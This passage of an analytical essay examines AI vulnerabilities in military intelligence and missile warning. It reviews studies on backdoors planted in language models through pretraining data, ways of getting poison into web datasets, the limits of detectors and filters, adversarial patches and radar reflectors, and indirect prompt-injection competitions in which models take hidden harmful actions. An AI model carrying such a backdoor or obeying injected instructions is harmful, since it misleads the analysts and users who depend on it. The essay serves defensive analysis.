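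Smaller doses were much less effective. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for a similar model given the full dose. Each figure comes from a single training run. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times the number that sufficed to make models produce gibberish, and here it barely worked, so the 250-document result should not be generalised to all backdoors.

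The subtler danger for intelligence work is a model that leans one way on a chosen subject without doing anything conspicuous. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences, for example favouring Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of its pretraining data poisoned, their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the planted choice 71.5 per cent of the time after pretraining, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 per cent, so most of the bias had gone. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

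| Experiment | Largest model | Poison | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Gibberish on a trigger | Worked at every size; no test after fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary trigger | 4 billion | 0.1% of the text, about 500,000 documents | Running an attacker's command | 92.7% of prompts after clean training, with 32 tries each |
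| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | 4 billion | 2,500 documents | Running an attacker's command | 1.4% of prompts, with 32 tries each |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 0.1% of the text | Preferring one company to another | A shift of 19 points, falling to under 3 after fine-tuning |

Model size had opposite effects in the two 2026 experiments. The planted command survived clean training better in larger models, while the planted preference survived worse. One speculative explanation is that the backdoor command goes unused during clean fine-tuning, so nothing in that training corrects it, whereas a preference affects ordinary answers and is corrected along with them. The teams used different models, data and measures, and all the models were small by current standards.

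A hostile state would presumably want something between the two, such as a model that reliably plays down one country's military preparations but otherwise behaves normally. Neither experiment produced that. Hu and colleagues say their attack plants a fixed string and they have not shown whether behaviour the model must work out for itself would last as well.

### Getting poison into public data

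The researchers in all these experiments put the poison into the training data themselves, but an outsider would have to get it there through the web. In 2023 *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, argued that this was possible and described two routes. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than files, so an attacker could buy expired domains on those lists and change what the addresses return. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses. Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, equal to about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training dataset.

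But Wikipedia is a small part of modern training data, and developers discard most of what they collect from the web. Graf and colleagues therefore tracked text planted in comment sections through the whole process. They simulated the planting on saved copies of about 182,000 web pages, of which 3.4 per cent had comments. Text extraction kept the planted comment on 72 per cent of those, and 5.5 per cent of what remained passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in the training data.

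At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the finished data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But the figure of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly poison, while the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words on pages full of other text. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments would have the same effect, and it's doubtful that they would. Advertisements, which also let strangers put text on other people's pages, did not work at all because the standard web crawl does not capture their contents.

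### Filtering the data

Defenders can act before, during or after training, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Before training, they can filter the data by removing examples that differ from the rest. But an attacker who knows roughly how the filter works can design poisoned examples that pass as normal. The best-known account of this problem is *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh and colleagues).

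In the comment simulation, ordinary filters passed 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments and 7.2 per cent of pages with their natural comments. The filters did little to screen for hostile intent because developers built them to remove poor writing rather than hostile writing.

Some developers also have another AI model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on several kinds of poison, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting therefore works best against the kind of poison used in the 250-document study and worst against false statements, which are more useful for misleading an analyst. Hu and colleagues similarly found that poison written as ordinary prose was far more effective than poison laid out as sample conversations (92.7 per cent against 3.2 per cent with the ordinary trigger).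 Ordinary prose also gives a filter less to catch.

Filtering is even harder when an attack needs so few documents. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and an attacker has planted 2,500, a filter that catches 90 per cent of them still leaves enough for the attack to work.

### Images and infrared

Missile warning depends on heat and radar echoes rather than text. *Physical Backdoor*, a 2024 paper on backdoors triggered by temperature in thermal-infrared cameras, is one of the closer published parallels. These cameras detect people and vehicles by their warmth. According to the paper, earlier backdoor research had concentrated on visible light and hardly explored thermal infrared. An adversary could control the temperature of its own equipment, but detecting a pedestrian with a camera is very different from recognising a burning rocket motor from orbit, and the paper does not show that a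 missile's plume could carry a trigger.

Experiments on poisoning image data often assume that the attacker can alter a large share of the training set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested attacks that put a small visible mark on 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training pictures and changed their labels to match. Changing the labels in an intelligence agency's collection would take an insider or a contractor who supplies the labels.

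For a 2024 competition on finding backdoors, the organisers planted 16 triggers in one image classifier. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists the results. Small images pasted onto a photograph caused the planted error 92 to 98 per cent of the time. Changing the style of the whole picture, such as by giving it a wood-grain texture, worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Real objects in the scene, such as a fork or a chair, worked only 18 to 43 per cent of the time. The range for real objects is the most relevant here, because a state under satellite surveillance can put objects beside its launchers but cannot paste images into another country's photographs. The figures come from everyday pictures and a single model, and may not hold for overhead imagery.

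Poisoning can also affect models that work with lists of numbers, such as radar tracks. Hershkovitz cites a 2018 study on the drug warfarin in which small changes to medical data misdirected a clinical model. That model performed regression, predicting a quantity rather than a category, as software does when it estimates where a missile will land. In missile warning, though, engineers can calculate the landing point from physics and don't need a model to learn it from examples.

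### Searching for hidden triggers

The largest public test of backdoor detection is TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Staff at NIST trained many models, hid backdoors in some, and ran each research team's detector on models the team had never seen.

The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that would set off hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful.

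The usual score for a detector is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best trigger-inversion scores were between 0.86 and 0.93 in the image-classification rounds and between 0.92 and 0.95 in the earlier text rounds. The best score was only 0.71 for a model that inspected network traffic. In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams scored 1.00. These scores overstate the method's performance somewhat because they come only from the 17 rounds in which it performed acceptably, a little more than half of the programme.

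The perfect scores came from models of about seven billion parameters, with fixed phrases for both the triggers and the outputs. The same report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection obsolete, but that warning concerns much larger models, and triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

Even in that round, the detectors' success depended on strong backdoors. NIST admitted a model to the test only if every trigger in it worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers later ran four detectors that had earned perfect scores on a dozen models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. In a separate question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so they are not always much harder to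 detect. But the backdoors that survived clean training in the 2026 agent experiment were often weak, and an attacker who can expose a model to the trigger many times does not need a strong one.

BAIT, the most successful backdoor detector for language models, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. It tries each possible opening word and checks whether the model is unusually certain to continue with one fixed sentence. On a mixed collection of 125 models, about half of them backdoored, it scored 0.98, while older methods averaged 0.61. BAIT suits backdoors that always produce the same words, but it would presumably have no fixed sentence to find if a backdoor made a model leave certain reports out of a summary.

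False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models can learn misleading associations from their data, such as cows with grass, which detectors can mistake for planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these associations natural trojans and note that an attacker might exploit them too. A model whose training images showed mobile launchers only in forests could have such a weakness without any tampering.

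As with missile alarms, this problem is worse when the threat is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of the models a ministry buys contain a backdoor, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag nine with backdoors and 99 without. If the ministry rejected every flagged model, most of those it rejected would be clean.

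Someone then has to decide whether a flagged model is really compromised, and seeing the trigger would help. In the 2024 competition, 100 people looked at reconstructed triggers and chose from eight descriptions of what they showed. When shown reconstructions from the TrojAI group that came second, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish and 88 per cent a sandwich, but only 5 per cent recognised elephant skin and 3 per cent an apple, both worse than chance.

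After finding a backdoor, the teams could reduce its effect by retraining or pruning the model, but Reese and colleagues write that removing one completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. Hershkovitz goes further and describes detection and defence in general as weak relative to the scale of the threat. That is fair for subtle distortions and very large models, but too pessimistic for a fixed backdoor in a model small enough to search thoroughly.

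### Voting among separately trained models

Another defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. The defender doesn't need to find the poison. Levine and Feizi developed a version of this in 2021. Since each training example belongs to only one part, a single poisoned example can corrupt at most one model and change at most one vote.

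Suppose that 50 models vote on whether a photograph shows unusual activity, and 40 answer no and 10 answer yes. Each vote that an attacker changes takes one from the majority and adds one to the minority. After 14 changes the result is 26 to 24 and the answer is still no. After 15 it is a tie at 25 each. In general the answer is safe against $k$ changed votes as long as

$$n_1 - k > n_2 + k$$

where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winning answer and $n_2$ the number for the other. The attacker therefore needs poison in at least 15 of the 50 parts, however cleverly they design it. Filters and trigger searches offer no guarantee of that kind.

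The guarantee is weakest for doubtful photographs, which matter most. A clear photograph may produce a vote of 48 to 2, which survives 22 changes, but a doubtful one may split the models 27 to 23, and then two changes are enough for a tie.

It also assumes that the attacker can reach only a few parts. If the attacker's 250 documents happened to be spread evenly across the 50 parts, each part would contain five, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The attack might still fail, because five documents may be too few to teach any one model a backdoor, but the defender could not rely on that. Putting all of a supplier's data in the same part would help against a single bad supplier.

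Each model also learns from only a fiftieth of the data. If an agency had 30 photographs of a new type of launcher, at least 20 of the 50 models would be trained without any of them. This is a serious drawback for a warning system, which exists to detect rare events.

Finally, the 50 models need to be independent. Training a language model from scratch is so expensive that a defender would be tempted to fine-tune 50 copies of one commercial model on different data. Every copy would then contain any backdoor in the original, and all 50 could change their votes together. That would be a common-mode failure, like two sensors reporting through one compromised program.

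### What carries over to closed military data

If engineers replaced the hand-written rules in missile warning with a learned model, they would train it on government sensor recordings and simulations, which outsiders cannot edit. An attacker would need an insider, a compromised supplier, or control over what the sensors recorded. Souly and colleagues say an adversary could infiltrate the outside contractors who provide much fine-tuning data, but add that nobody has closely studied how practical this would be.

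Smaller datasets are easier to check for poisoned examples, since a team can look at every one of 5,000 labelled images but cannot read 260 billion tokens. But adding more clean data may not dilute the poison, because experiments found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Those experiments used language models, and their finding may not apply to radar or infrared data.

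An agency could fine-tune a commercial language model on a classified network using only secret, carefully checked documents and still have a backdoor from the model's pretraining on web data, as the agent experiment suggests. Languages with little text on the web may be especially vulnerable, because an attacker needs less material to make up a noticeable share of it. Graf and colleagues raise this risk for developers of models in those languages, but it would apply equally to an agency that uses AI to read an adversary's press.

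Adapting detectors to new models can also take too long. In TrojAI, detectors often needed retuning when the type of model or the training settings changed. When NIST revised one language-model round, BAIT worked on the new version without adjustment, but its developers say the next team's entry arrived weeks later. According to its strategy memorandum, the Pentagon wants new commercial models within 30 days of release, and many of those are far larger than any tested in TrojAI.

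Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean training data, so they recommend monitoring what an agent does and blocking dangerous commands before they run. This is sensible for agents, because a command to download and run an unknown program looks suspicious whatever caused it. The same check would do little for an intelligence summary. A false report of no unusual activity at a missile base, produced by a backdoor, looks the same as a true one, and an analyst can tell them apart only by checking the photographs.

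## Tests of false inputs and altered outputs

A model trained on clean data can still give wrong answers if someone falsifies its inputs. The best-known example is a study by Eykholt and colleagues, usually remembered for its stickers on a stop sign. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes the study as a test of printed changes to signs at varied viewing distances and angles. The stickers caused a model that nobody had tampered with to misclassify the sign, so this was not data poisoning, although writers sometimes cite it as such. Checking the training data would not have prevented the error, nor would retraining on the same clean data have fixed it.

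Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, applies the same distinction to intelligence. Her example of a false input is drone imagery that an adversary has modified to disguise a mobile missile launcher.

To modify the image file, the adversary would need access to the drone's data link or the computers that process its pictures. Repainting the launcher requires no such access, but the paint has to work at whatever distance, angle and light the drone sees it in. Most published attacks on overhead imagery edit the file.

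### RAND's feasibility study

The most detailed sceptical study is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable target from American military AI. In their scenario, AI searches photographs, radar images and intercepted communications, and people review what it finds. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies, and that ordinary camouflage and concealment are often cheaper and work better.

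The study covered only false negatives. It left out decoys, which make AI detect something that is not there, and attacks that involve breaking into a network. Its reassuring findings therefore do not apply to a fabricated attack or to an intruder already inside the system.

One experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know about a model, and let the attacker change every pixel of an image. A simple model classified 73 per cent of small everyday pictures correctly before the attack. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to practise on a substitute, still cut it to 18 per cent. Keeping the model secret therefore helped very little, which is somewhat at odds with the study's argument that attacks demand too much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues reply that a real attacker would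 struggle to build a good substitute and then to deliver the attack.

They tested printed patches in the field by driving a Jeep around a desert property, with patches on it and along its route, while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). When they edited the same kind of patch into image files, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches confused the models at around 100 feet, where one Jeep could be detected as two objects, but stopped working above that because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

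*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a technical paper on the same test by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". That is harsher than the RAND report's account of the results at 100 feet. Hartnett and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not explore the possibilities systematically and judged some results by eye. The target models were not very good either. None had been tuned for the site, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch.

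Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker facing a distant sensor would need patches at least the size of football fields. This may overstate the size needed, since a sensor with a lens good enough to show a vehicle from far away would also show a patch on the vehicle's roof. They also calculated that a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would still let the AI identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, because video has 30 frames a second and the patch would fail in one frame in a hundred. This calculation treats each frame as a separate chance, but neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

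### Later tests on vehicles

Later research has both supported and challenged RAND's findings. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a car detector whose workings they knew completely. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards both finding an object and identifying it. Patches edited into the image files cut the score from 56 to between 6 and 11.

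About 36 of the 50 points lost came from covering the car's roof with any pattern at all, since a random pattern of the same size cut the score to 20. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised pattern. Their confidence figures support this, as the detector's confidence fell by 73 per cent with the optimised patch and 29 per cent with the random one. But the detection scores matter more to someone trying to hide a vehicle, and they fit RAND's view that crude concealment accounts for most of the effect.

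They also report results for printed patches, with cameras about 40 and 60 metres above three cars. The detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level, which is a better result for the attacker than the desert test. But a detector can lose half its confidence and still report a car, and the physical results do not include how many cars it missed. The table of these results cites an earlier study, Du, Chen and colleagues' *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so the results may not be independent of that study. Du and colleagues had already photographed printed patches from above and concluded that the threat was realistic.

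An adversary who did not want to mark a vehicle could place patches on the ground around it. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) claim strong results with this approach in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*. Woo and Lee found that strips around the car reduced confidence more than a roof patch did in image files, but less in tests with printed patches. They suggest that small placement errors or a change of viewpoint spoil the strips' effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

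Shrestha and colleagues designed decals that could be printed on an ordinary printer and would fit on a flat part of a vehicle. In simulation, their decal defeated one model 69 per cent of the time from heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera's viewing angle was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of heights, which puts the true success rate below 13.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They warn against applying this limit to full-size vehicles outdoors. The simulated success rate was 12.1 per cent, and an attack with that rate would fail 21 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time, so the test cannot show that simulation exaggerates the danger.

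Another of their experiments helps explain why results on image files look so much worse for the defender. They designed a separate patch for each of 24 chosen pictures, and every patch hid its vehicle. A single printable patch designed to work on all vehicles succeeded on 42 per cent of the same pictures. An adversary under satellite surveillance does not know exactly what the picture will look like, so it has to use something closer to the general-purpose patch.

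Height matters mainly because it reduces detail. At the resolution for which Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals, a 2-metre patch is about 36 pixels wide. A well-known set of satellite pictures, which the RAND team used to train a model, has a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, so the same patch would be fewer than 7 pixels wide. A satellite with sharper optics would pick up more of the pattern, so better cameras may help the deceiver as well as the analyst.

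RAND's argument about knowledge has weakened more than its argument about distance. *ColorFD* (2026) presents an attack on overhead imagery that requires no knowledge of a model's internals and matches or beats methods that require it. The attack queries the model repeatedly, so it is better suited to commercial products than to classified ones. Its physical test used coloured paper in a controlled setting.

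### Radar images and intercepted speech

Imaging radar works at night and through smoke. The usual kind, synthetic aperture radar (SAR), combines echoes collected along a satellite's or aircraft's path into a detailed image. Early-warning radars track missiles in flight and use different software, so tests on SAR are relevant to intelligence assessments but only distantly to missile warning.

SAR images are hard for people to read, which makes it tempting to leave the job to AI. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots in SAR images. Placing a reflector on the centre of each vehicle lowered a model's detection score from 57 to 32, while reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the model scored 56. Zhang and colleagues judged reflectors a poor way to hide something, partly because bright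 spots attract attention. But they retrained the model only against reflectors in the centre of a vehicle, and an adversary could place them elsewhere.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, present a method for choosing where to place reflectors even when the attacker does not know the angle from which the radar will look. In simulation, four reflectors fooled a target-recognition model 69.1 per cent of the time, though the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They write that nobody had yet physically demonstrated any such attack on synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, propose an attack resembling electronic jamming and claim only "strong potential" for physical use.

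Radar models can learn misleading associations, just as models trained on ordinary photographs can learn to associate cows with grass. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that SAR recognition models rely more on the background than on the target.

| Test | What changed | Attacker's knowledge of the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, desert | Printed patches on and near a real Jeep | Full | Confused models at about 30 metres, but not from much higher |
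| Woo and Lee, digital | Image files | Full | Detection score fell from 56 to between 6 and 11 |
| Woo and Lee, printed | Patches on and around real cars | Full | Confidence fell to 20–75% of normal |
| Shrestha and colleagues, printed | Decals on model vehicles | Full | No successes in 21 pairs of photographs |
| Zhang and colleagues, radar | Simulated reflectors on vehicles | None needed | Score fell from 57 to 32, then rose to 56 after retraining |
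| Lemeire and colleagues, radar | Simulated reflectors on and near a target | Full | Fooled the model 69.1% of the time |

RAND also tested AI that identifies speakers in intercepted communications. The system named the right speaker 82 per cent of the time on unaltered recordings. Accuracy fell to 70 per cent under a sophisticated adversarial attack, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent at a lower sampling rate. The comparison somewhat favours the two cruder methods, because other researchers had designed the sophisticated attack to fool transcription software. Zhang and colleagues were less dismissive of attacks on speech systems than of attacks on image systems. They cite a newer attack that succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time when played aloud, though mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

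### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different sensors, because a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar. They also warn that combining them badly can create new failures. Their example is an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and discarded the record of her movement each time. The software had received data about her but failed to determine that she was crossing the road. A simple majority vote among the sensors would not have helped, since two of the three types had failed to identify her correctly.

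No attacker was involved, but one could exploit the same design. An adversary could disrupt the tracking of a missile launcher without making it invisible, if changing its apparent identity every few seconds made the software lose its record of where the launcher had been. RAND recommends continuing to track an object when its label changes. The program that does this also needs protection from tampering, as the earlier arithmetic on shared fusion programs showed.

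### Synthetic satellite images

All these tests started from a real scene or picture. A generative model can instead produce a satellite image of something that never existed, such as a column of launchers on a road that was actually empty. The adversary doesn't have to print a pattern that works from every angle, and the image may deceive people as well as AI. However, the adversary would have difficulty getting it in front of an analyst.

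An attacker would need access to a government satellite's data link or ground computers to change its pictures. More organizations handle commercial imagery. Hartnett and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters images as they travel from the service that collects them to another that processes them. They considered small changes to pixels, but the same attacker could replace the whole picture. The easiest method is probably to publish a fake image online and wait for an open-source analyst to find it.

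The vehicle experiments do not show how well a detector would catch such an image. A detector trained to spot small adversarial patterns might find none, because every part of the picture could look normal. Analysts could compare the image with radar or another company's photograph from the same hour, if one existed. No public tests appear to measure how often analysts in a working intelligence organisation catch synthetic satellite images, or how long they take.

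### Hidden instructions and planted documents

Language models that summarise intelligence are also vulnerable to false input from the planted documents described earlier. When those documents contain hidden instructions, researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest public test, a competition in which 464 participants made 271,000 attacks on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent for the least resistant. An attack counted as successful only if it made the model take a harmful action and also met a test of concealment. Participants could see the whole conversation, an advantage that an outsider attacking a classified system would lack.

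A low success rate offers less protection when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones, and a skilled attacker learns from failures. A state could still plant hundreds of documents with little effort. It could also practise attacks on other models first, since attacks that beat the most resistant models worked on others 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

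Another test, *INFUSE* (2026), found a higher average success rate, at 19.6 per cent when an AI judged the attacks and 15.4 per cent when a set of fixed checks did. Newer models did not always resist better. Attacks succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12.6 per cent against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4 per cent against the small GPT-5-Nano. This may be because a weaker model sometimes fails to carry out the attacker's instructions competently, though these figures cannot confirm this. The competition likewise found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

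These differences between models deserve some caution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan, a security-testing company, inserted hidden instructions into 85 recorded tasks and replayed them on a new model. The attacking AI had trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so another model might do well partly because the attacks did not suit it. A buyer comparing two models for intelligence work would need attacks developed against each.

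The *INFUSE* averages come from models running without added defences. A working system would probably screen documents before a model read them, or limit what the model could do, and attacks on it might succeed much less often. The size of the reduction depends on whether the attackers know about the defence and have had time to adapt, as it does with the filters that screen training data. The averages are a poor estimate of the risk in a protected system, but they still give good reason not to rely on the model's own judgement.

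Most of these tests also concerned agents that carry out tasks, such as writing code or managing someone's files. An intelligence summary is harder to score. An attack has clearly succeeded if a hidden instruction makes a model send a file to a stranger, but two careful analysts might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong if the instruction made it describe a missile exercise as "unusual" instead of "routine".

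An adversary can also plant a false claim without a hidden instruction. Suppose five websites carry the same invented report of warheads leaving a storage site. A model that summarises them as "five sources report movement" has followed its instructions correctly, and a filter that looks for commands would find nothing. The reader may take the five sources as independent confirmation when one author wrote them all. A low rate of obedience to hidden instructions does not measure how often a model would make this mistake.

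### Changing the result after the model has finished

An attacker who controls the screen does not need to understand the model. If a model correctly reports no launches and stores the number zero, an intruder can still make the screen show 12 missiles by changing that number in the database or altering the program that draws the display. Engineers could test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong with it. The Stuxnet sabotage program similarly fed false readings to operators at an Iranian nuclear plant.

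*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that cyberattacks on a system's AI component are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its inputs if the attacker already has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. It recommends adding attacks on the AI component to ordinary security tests.

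RAND set aside attacks through the network partly because an intruder with network access could do something more destructive than alter a few pixels. That reasoning is persuasive for ordinary sabotage, but an adversary who wants a false warning believed needs the system to keep running and appear healthy. Changing one displayed number may suit that purpose better than shutting down the network.

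Digital signatures can protect a result on its way to the reader. The computer that produces the result attaches a code made with a secret key, and the receiving computer uses the code to check that nobody has altered the message since. The check does not show that the result was right when the computer signed it. It also does not stop an intruder from changing the picture after the receiving computer has accepted the message, so the example with 12 missiles could still occur at that stage.

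An independent display covers that last step if it runs different software on a separate machine and gets its data by another route. Officers could then compare the two screens, much as they can check a track by telephoning a radar crew.

Neither safeguard seems to have public test results in missile warning. A useful test would show officers a false track on one screen and measure how many noticed it, how long they took, and which screen they believed. Missile-warning crews may well run such exercises without publishing the results.

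## Experiments on how people respond to doubtful warnings

A false track on a screen causes harm only if someone believes it, but people can also make the mistake of dismissing a real one. Researchers have studied both mistakes with war games, surveys and a virtual-reality simulation. Few participants faced anything as specific as a tampered missile warning. More often they dealt with a hacked launch system or an aircraft that was hard to identify, so the exact details of what they saw and had to decide matter.

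### A war game with hacked nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a crisis game that 580 people played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising there and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using them first.

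The teams differed only in whether they knew of a way to hack the rival's NC3 (an exploit), a way for the rival to hack theirs (a vulnerability), both or neither. Schneider and colleagues assigned these conditions at random. An attack by either side had a high chance of success and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Attacked the rival's NC3, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
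|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given the means | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given the means | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only nine of the 97 that played the second did. With so few cases, the difference between 21 and 11 per cent may be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all nine teams having an exploit. Players mostly said they used the exploit to limit the rival's ability to launch. Many combined it with plans to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons by other means, such as air strikes. Teams were so confident in hacking that a little over 30 per cent of those without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

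Fear of being hacked had a different effect. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. This is modest evidence that suspicion of tampering can hold leaders back, which the arithmetic of false alarms could not settle. But these players doubted their ability to launch, and none had to decide whether a warning was true. A leader who thinks the missiles may not fire has a good reason not to start a war, but one who thinks the radar picture may be false could still fear losing everything by waiting.

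The more worrying response to vulnerability was to take control away from the centre. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams gave lower-level commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch. One team, which had both an exploit and a vulnerability, planned to have local commanders retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under that rule, a break-in meant only to corrupt a display, or a software fault that looked like a break-in, might start a nuclear war.

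Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, and no live opponent responded to the teams' moves. The players also knew for certain whether they were vulnerable, which a real government would rarely know. However, more than half of the players described themselves as senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience. Teams with a nuclear expert were not clearly more cautious. Six of those 48 teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, compared with three of the other 49.

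### Reactions to an automated launch system

Some of the teams that turned to automation hoped it would deter their rival. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how people on the rival's side might react. They ran experiments with 800 British adults in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of the British Parliament later that year.

Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read his threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, and each MP read both. Schwartz and Horowitz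 asked how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and whether Britain should defy it. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake when NATO had obeyed the warning.

In the first experiment, people rated nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely if the system was automated, and accidental use about 13 points more likely. The second experiment dropped a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. The results were similar, but the effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

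The MPs saw much less difference, on average putting the risk of an accident at 28 per cent with automation and 26 per cent without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Automation also did not noticeably change how likely they thought Russia was to carry out the threat, though it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may expect a country to test such a system properly before switching it on.

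Participants in these experiments judged a machine that belonged to another country and could fire nuclear weapons by itself. None of them received a warning or used an AI system. Someone who distrusts such a machine may still accept an AI summary of radar reports without question, because a person appears to be making the decision.

### Fifteen minutes in virtual reality

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, comes much closer to the decision a leader would face. The participant plays the American president. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg peace-research institute where Kütt works, describes the scenario. Early-warning systems report that nuclear missiles are on their way, and the president has 15 minutes to respond. The military offers retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

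Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations with the simulation. According to a seminar notice from Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, the results cast doubt on whether any American president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. Riles reports in the newsletter *Everyday Ambassador* that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when told that the warning was uncertain or might be a false alarm.

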